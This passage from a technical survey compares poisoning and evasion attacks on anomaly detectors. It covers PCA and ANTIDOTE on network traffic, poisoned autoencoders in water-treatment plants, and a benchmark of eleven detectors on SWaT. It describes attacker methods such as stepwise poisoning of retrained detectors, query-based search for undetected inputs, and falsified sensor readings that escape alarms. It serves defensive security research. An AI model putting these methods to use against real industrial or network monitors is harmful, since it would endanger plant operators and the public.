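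At any level of chaff, ANTIDOTE missed about half as many floods as PCA. It was slightly worse on clean data but already better when chaff raised traffic by 5%. At 10%, its AUC was higher on most of the 144 routes, and on the routes where PCA did better, both detectors were nearly perfect.

ANTIDOTE also resisted gradual poisoning better than PCA. When the attacker added 2% more chaff each week, ANTIDOTE still missed fewer than 20% of floods after ten weeks, while PCA missed more than half. With weekly growth of 5% or 15%, ANTIDOTE's miss rate rose at first and then fell, because the larger amounts of chaff became easier to recognise and discard.

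Although ANTIDOTE missed half as many floods as PCA, it still missed roughly 14% at 10% chaff from the locally informed attacker, almost four times PCA's rate on clean data. The attacks were also designed for PCA. The all-knowing attacker did the most damage to PCA but the least to ANTIDOTE, which probably reflects the attack's design more than the strength of the defence. Nelson leaves open what the worst attack on ANTIDOTE would be. Random chaff remained a problem because it shifted about half of the intervals, making it unclear which half was normal.

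The MAD can also be insensitive to rare normal behaviour. In the three-dimensional example with 96 inliers on the first axis and four on the second, the MAD is 0 along both the second and third axes, so it provides no basis for choosing the correct plane, even without outliers.

### Autoencoders that retrain in industrial plants

Operators of industrial control systems also retrain their detectors as equipment and operating conditions change. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tested whether an attacker could exploit this retraining in an autoencoder detector. The attacker falsifies a sensor's readings, for example by reporting a low water level so that a full tank overflows. The plant's controller and the detector receive the same false readings. The attacker knows the autoencoder's weights and training schedule, but the operator retrains it only on data that has raised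 no alarm.

The researchers built two poisoning methods. One moves the false readings step by step from normal values towards the planned attack. The other works backwards through the training process to estimate which readings would most reduce the detector's error on the attack. They counted a poisoning attempt as successful only if the detector accepted the planned attack and raised no false alarms on normal data. This criterion is stricter than the measure used in the Abilene study, which was the average share of floods missed.

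The stepwise method could hide a distortion of up to 0.4 on an artificial wave with values between −1 and 1, but only with more poisoned samples than clean training samples. Neither method could hide a significant rise above the wave's highest point when the detector worked on short overlapping sequences, as plant detectors usually do. Most of the real attacks tested next also pushed a reading outside its normal range.

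Those attacks came from SWaT, a data set recorded at a small water-treatment plant built for security research. Kravchik and Shabtai selected ten that involved falsified sensor readings. None could be hidden at full strength, so they scaled the attacks down and found four that the detector would accept. The table gives sizes as multiples of the sensor's normal range.

| False reading | Original size | Largest size accepted | What stopped it |
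|---|---|---|---|
| Third-stage tank level slowly falls | 0.893 | 0.551 | two more signals |
| First-stage tank level set high | 0.582 | 0.41 | two more signals |
| First-stage tank level set very low | 1.213 | 0.41 | two more signals |
| Fourth-stage tank level set low | 0.769 | 0.35 | alarm threshold cut from 0.2 to 0.1 |

The last attack needed no poisoning, because at the reduced size its error was already below the alarm threshold. Poisoning therefore made a difference for three of the ten attacks. In those three cases, the original detector monitored only two signals. Adding two related signals, such as the state of a pump or valve, blocked the poisoning, presumably because the false level no longer matched the other signals.

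Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that the laws of physics tie the signals together, and that a small network can't learn to accept the attack without getting normal data wrong. Their network differs from the ones that memorised all their training data, and a larger autoencoder might be easier to poison. Their results also show only that two particular poisoning methods failed, and a better one might still work.

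#### What the 2022 study added

*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) extends work the group presented in 2021 and shifts the emphasis from the detector's resilience to the effectiveness of the attacks. It adds two real-world data sets, tests whether poison made for one network works on others, and applies the stepwise attack to a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process.

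The simulation matters because recorded data do not change in response to false readings. In a running plant, the controller responds to a false reading by opening valves or starting pumps, which changes other readings. These changes can make the poison easier to detect or less effective. Kravchik and colleagues report that this feedback makes a controlled process considerably harder to poison.

They also propose and analyse several mitigations. Their description of the attacker shows a limit of the simplest mitigation from 2020, which was to add related sensors. Extra sensors protect against faults, but those in the same place often share the same protection and supplier, so an attacker who can falsify one may be able to falsify the others.

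The detector in this study raises an alarm only if the largest error across all signals stays above the threshold throughout a time window. This prevents false alarms from brief glitches, but it also makes it easier for a partly successful poisoning attack to escape detection, because a single time step below the threshold is enough to prevent an alarm for that window.

### Eleven detectors on the water-treatment data

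In August 2026, *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* compared eleven detectors on SWaT under the same kinds of contamination. The cleaned data contained 449,919 records with 44 features each, and 12.14% of the records came from attacks. The researchers used 70% of the data for training, 15% for setting thresholds and 15% for testing, and trained the detectors only on records they treated as normal.

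They contaminated the training data in three ways:

- Random injection adds attack records chosen at random and treats them as normal.
- Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack records closest to the average normal record.
- Feature noise alters some normal records with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is 15% of each feature's own.

The researchers contaminated the training data by injecting records equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the number of clean training records. At 10%, injected records made up about 9.1% of the final training set. The researchers repeated each test with three random seeds and used clean, labelled validation data to set a new threshold for each trained model.

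The table gives the largest drop in F1 over the twelve combinations of method and amount. The last column is the clean F1 minus this drop.

| Detector | Basis of its score | Clean F1 | Largest drop | F1 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | reconstruction of 30 time steps | 0.881 | 0.442 | 0.439 |
| Local outlier factor | density compared with neighbours | 0.876 | 0.660 | 0.216 |
| Angle-based detection | angles to nearby records | 0.874 | 0.674 | 0.200 |
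| Autoencoder | reconstruction of one record | 0.867 | 0.302 | 0.565 |
| Nearest neighbours | distance to the fifth-nearest record | 0.848 | 0.648 | 0.200 |
| One-class SVM | boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 0.068 | 0.746 |
| PCA | reconstruction of one record | 0.813 | 0.045 | 0.768 |
| Histograms | rarity of each feature's value | 0.771 | 0.007 | 0.764 |
| Cluster-based outlier factor | distance from clusters | 0.754 | 0.182 | 0.572 |
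| Isolation forest | number of splits needed | 0.733 | 0.000 | 0.733 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | distance from a trimmed centre | 0.726 | 0.126 | 0.600 |

Good results on clean data did not predict robustness. The five best detectors on clean data had the five largest drops, while PCA had the highest worst-case F1. The local outlier factor, angle-based detection and nearest neighbours ended up no better than a rule that flagged every test record, which would have an F1 of about 0.217.

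Random injection caused most of the damage, often at the smallest amount. At 1%, it reduced the local outlier factor's F1 from 0.876 to 0.398 and nearest neighbours' F1 from 0.848 to 0.335. These detectors compare each record with its nearest training records, so a few planted attack records can make similar attacks look normal. The random split may have exaggerated the effect, since records taken moments apart during one attack could be divided between the training and test sets.

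The LSTM autoencoder, which reads a sequence one step at a time, fell to 0.440 with 1% random injection. The ordinary autoencoder declined more slowly, reaching 0.566 at 10%. The two results are not directly comparable, because the LSTM version used a different split that kept records in time order and counted a 30-step window as anomalous if any step belonged to an attack. The researchers also chose both networks' final settings partly by their performance under 10% similarity-targeted injection, which gave them an advantage over PCA, which was not tuned this way.

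Feature noise had little effect on any detector, but the noise was small and independent from one reading to the next. A faulty sensor that drifted steadily in one direction could have a very different effect.

#### Why PCA's small loss is not a worst case

PCA collapsed in the Abilene study but dropped by only 0.045 here, where the contamination was much less dangerous. The researchers say they did not optimise it against any detector. Random injection mixes records from many attacks, whose pulls on the subspace may partly cancel. The similarity-targeted method may harm PCA even less, because it selects records close to the centre and squared error gives short vectors little weight. An attacker using the optimal changes Li and colleagues derived would choose very different data.

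The clean validation data also helped. The thresholds came from its labelled examples of attacks, and a new threshold can undo damage that only rescales the scores. The researchers acknowledge that assuming clean validation data may be optimistic, since the same error could contaminate it too. In the Abilene study, by contrast, PCA's threshold came from the poisoned training data.

Feature scaling probably protected PCA as well, but the experiment did not compare scaled and unscaled data. Scaling puts each feature's training values between 0 and 1, so a record with all 44 features in that range has a length of at most 6.6. A record that short cannot outweigh thousands of others the way a single distant outlier can. The protection is incomplete because an attack reading above the training range can still scale to more than 1.

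The minimum covariance determinant is a robust method that fits its centre and covariance to the most concentrated part of the data, yet its F1 fell by 0.126, nearly three times PCA's drop. PCA's F1 would probably have fallen more if the injected records had included the long, aligned outliers that ruin it. PCA was also less sensitive even on clean data, where it missed 31% of attacks and isolation forest, whose F1 never fell, missed 42%.

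The benchmark is still useful evidence about accidental contamination, such as attack records mislabelled as normal. PCA was a better choice than either autoencoder for that problem on this data set. The Abilene results are a more relevant test of PCA against an attacker who knows that the operator uses it.

### Evasion after training

A detector trained on clean data can still miss an attack that lies near its subspace. Nelson measured how much each unit of extra traffic on a route increased PCA's reconstruction error. After clean training, the increase was at least one unit on 99% of the routes in a typical week, but it was very small on the two routes between Chicago and Los Angeles. An attacker could send a large flood along either one undetected, without poisoning the training data. PCA-Grid happened to be more sensitive to traffic on those two routes, but both methods were moderately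 weak on a route through Washington.

An attacker may not need to know where these blind spots are. Nelson proves that if a detector's set of accepted inputs is convex, someone who can only submit inputs and see whether they raise an alarm can find an undetected input almost as close as possible to the intended one. If closeness is measured by the sum of the absolute changes, the number of attempts grows only polynomially with the number of features. The result covers PCA, whose accepted set is convex because the midpoint of two points near a subspace is also near it, but an autoencoder's accepted set may not be convex.

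In industrial plants, an attacker can evade a detector more easily by sending it different readings from those the controller receives. Kravchik and Shabtai describe a study by Erba and colleagues in which an attacker with this ability evaded an autoencoder monitoring a water-distribution system. Zizzo and colleagues gave attackers similar freedom and found that they could conceal most of the attacks in SWaT. Kravchik and colleagues consider it difficult to cause serious physical damage undetected when the detector and controller receive the same readings, so an attacker in that position may turn to poisoning instead.

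#### The Approximate Projection Autoencoder

In 2020, Goodge and colleagues proposed the Approximate Projection Autoencoder, a defence against evasion, and tested it on data from an industrial testbed with staged physical attacks. Both parts of the defence change how the detector scores an input after training.

The first part improves the latent code. An ordinary autoencoder encodes an input once and decodes the result, even if another code would have given a closer copy. The defence starts from the encoder's code and adjusts it by gradient descent to reduce the reconstruction error. If $g$ is the decoder, the score it approximates is

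$$s^*(x)=\min_z\|x-g(z)\| ,$$

the distance from $x$ to the closest output that the decoder can produce. By the triangle inequality, changing an input by a distance of 0.1 can change this score by at most 0.1. An ordinary autoencoder has no such limit, because a small change in the input may produce a very different code. An attacker could use this to make normal readings set off the alarm.

Improving the code helps less directly with hidden anomalies. The ordinary score is never below $s^*$, so a better code can only lower an anomaly's score or leave it unchanged. It helps if the scores of normal readings fall more, because the operator can then set a lower threshold. The search can also stop at a poor local minimum, and then the guarantee no longer holds exactly.

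The second part weights the features so that those with large errors on normal data don't dominate the score. Suppose one sensor normally has an error of 5 and another an error of 0.1, and an anomaly raises the second error to 1. The plain sum rises only from 5.1 to 6, so an attacker can hide the anomaly by reducing the first sensor's error by 0.9. If the detector divides each error by its normal size, the sum rises from 2 to 11, and the same change lowers it by only 0.18.

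Neither part helps if the decoder can already reproduce the anomaly, as a linear decoder can reproduce the reading (300, 300) in the two-sensor example.
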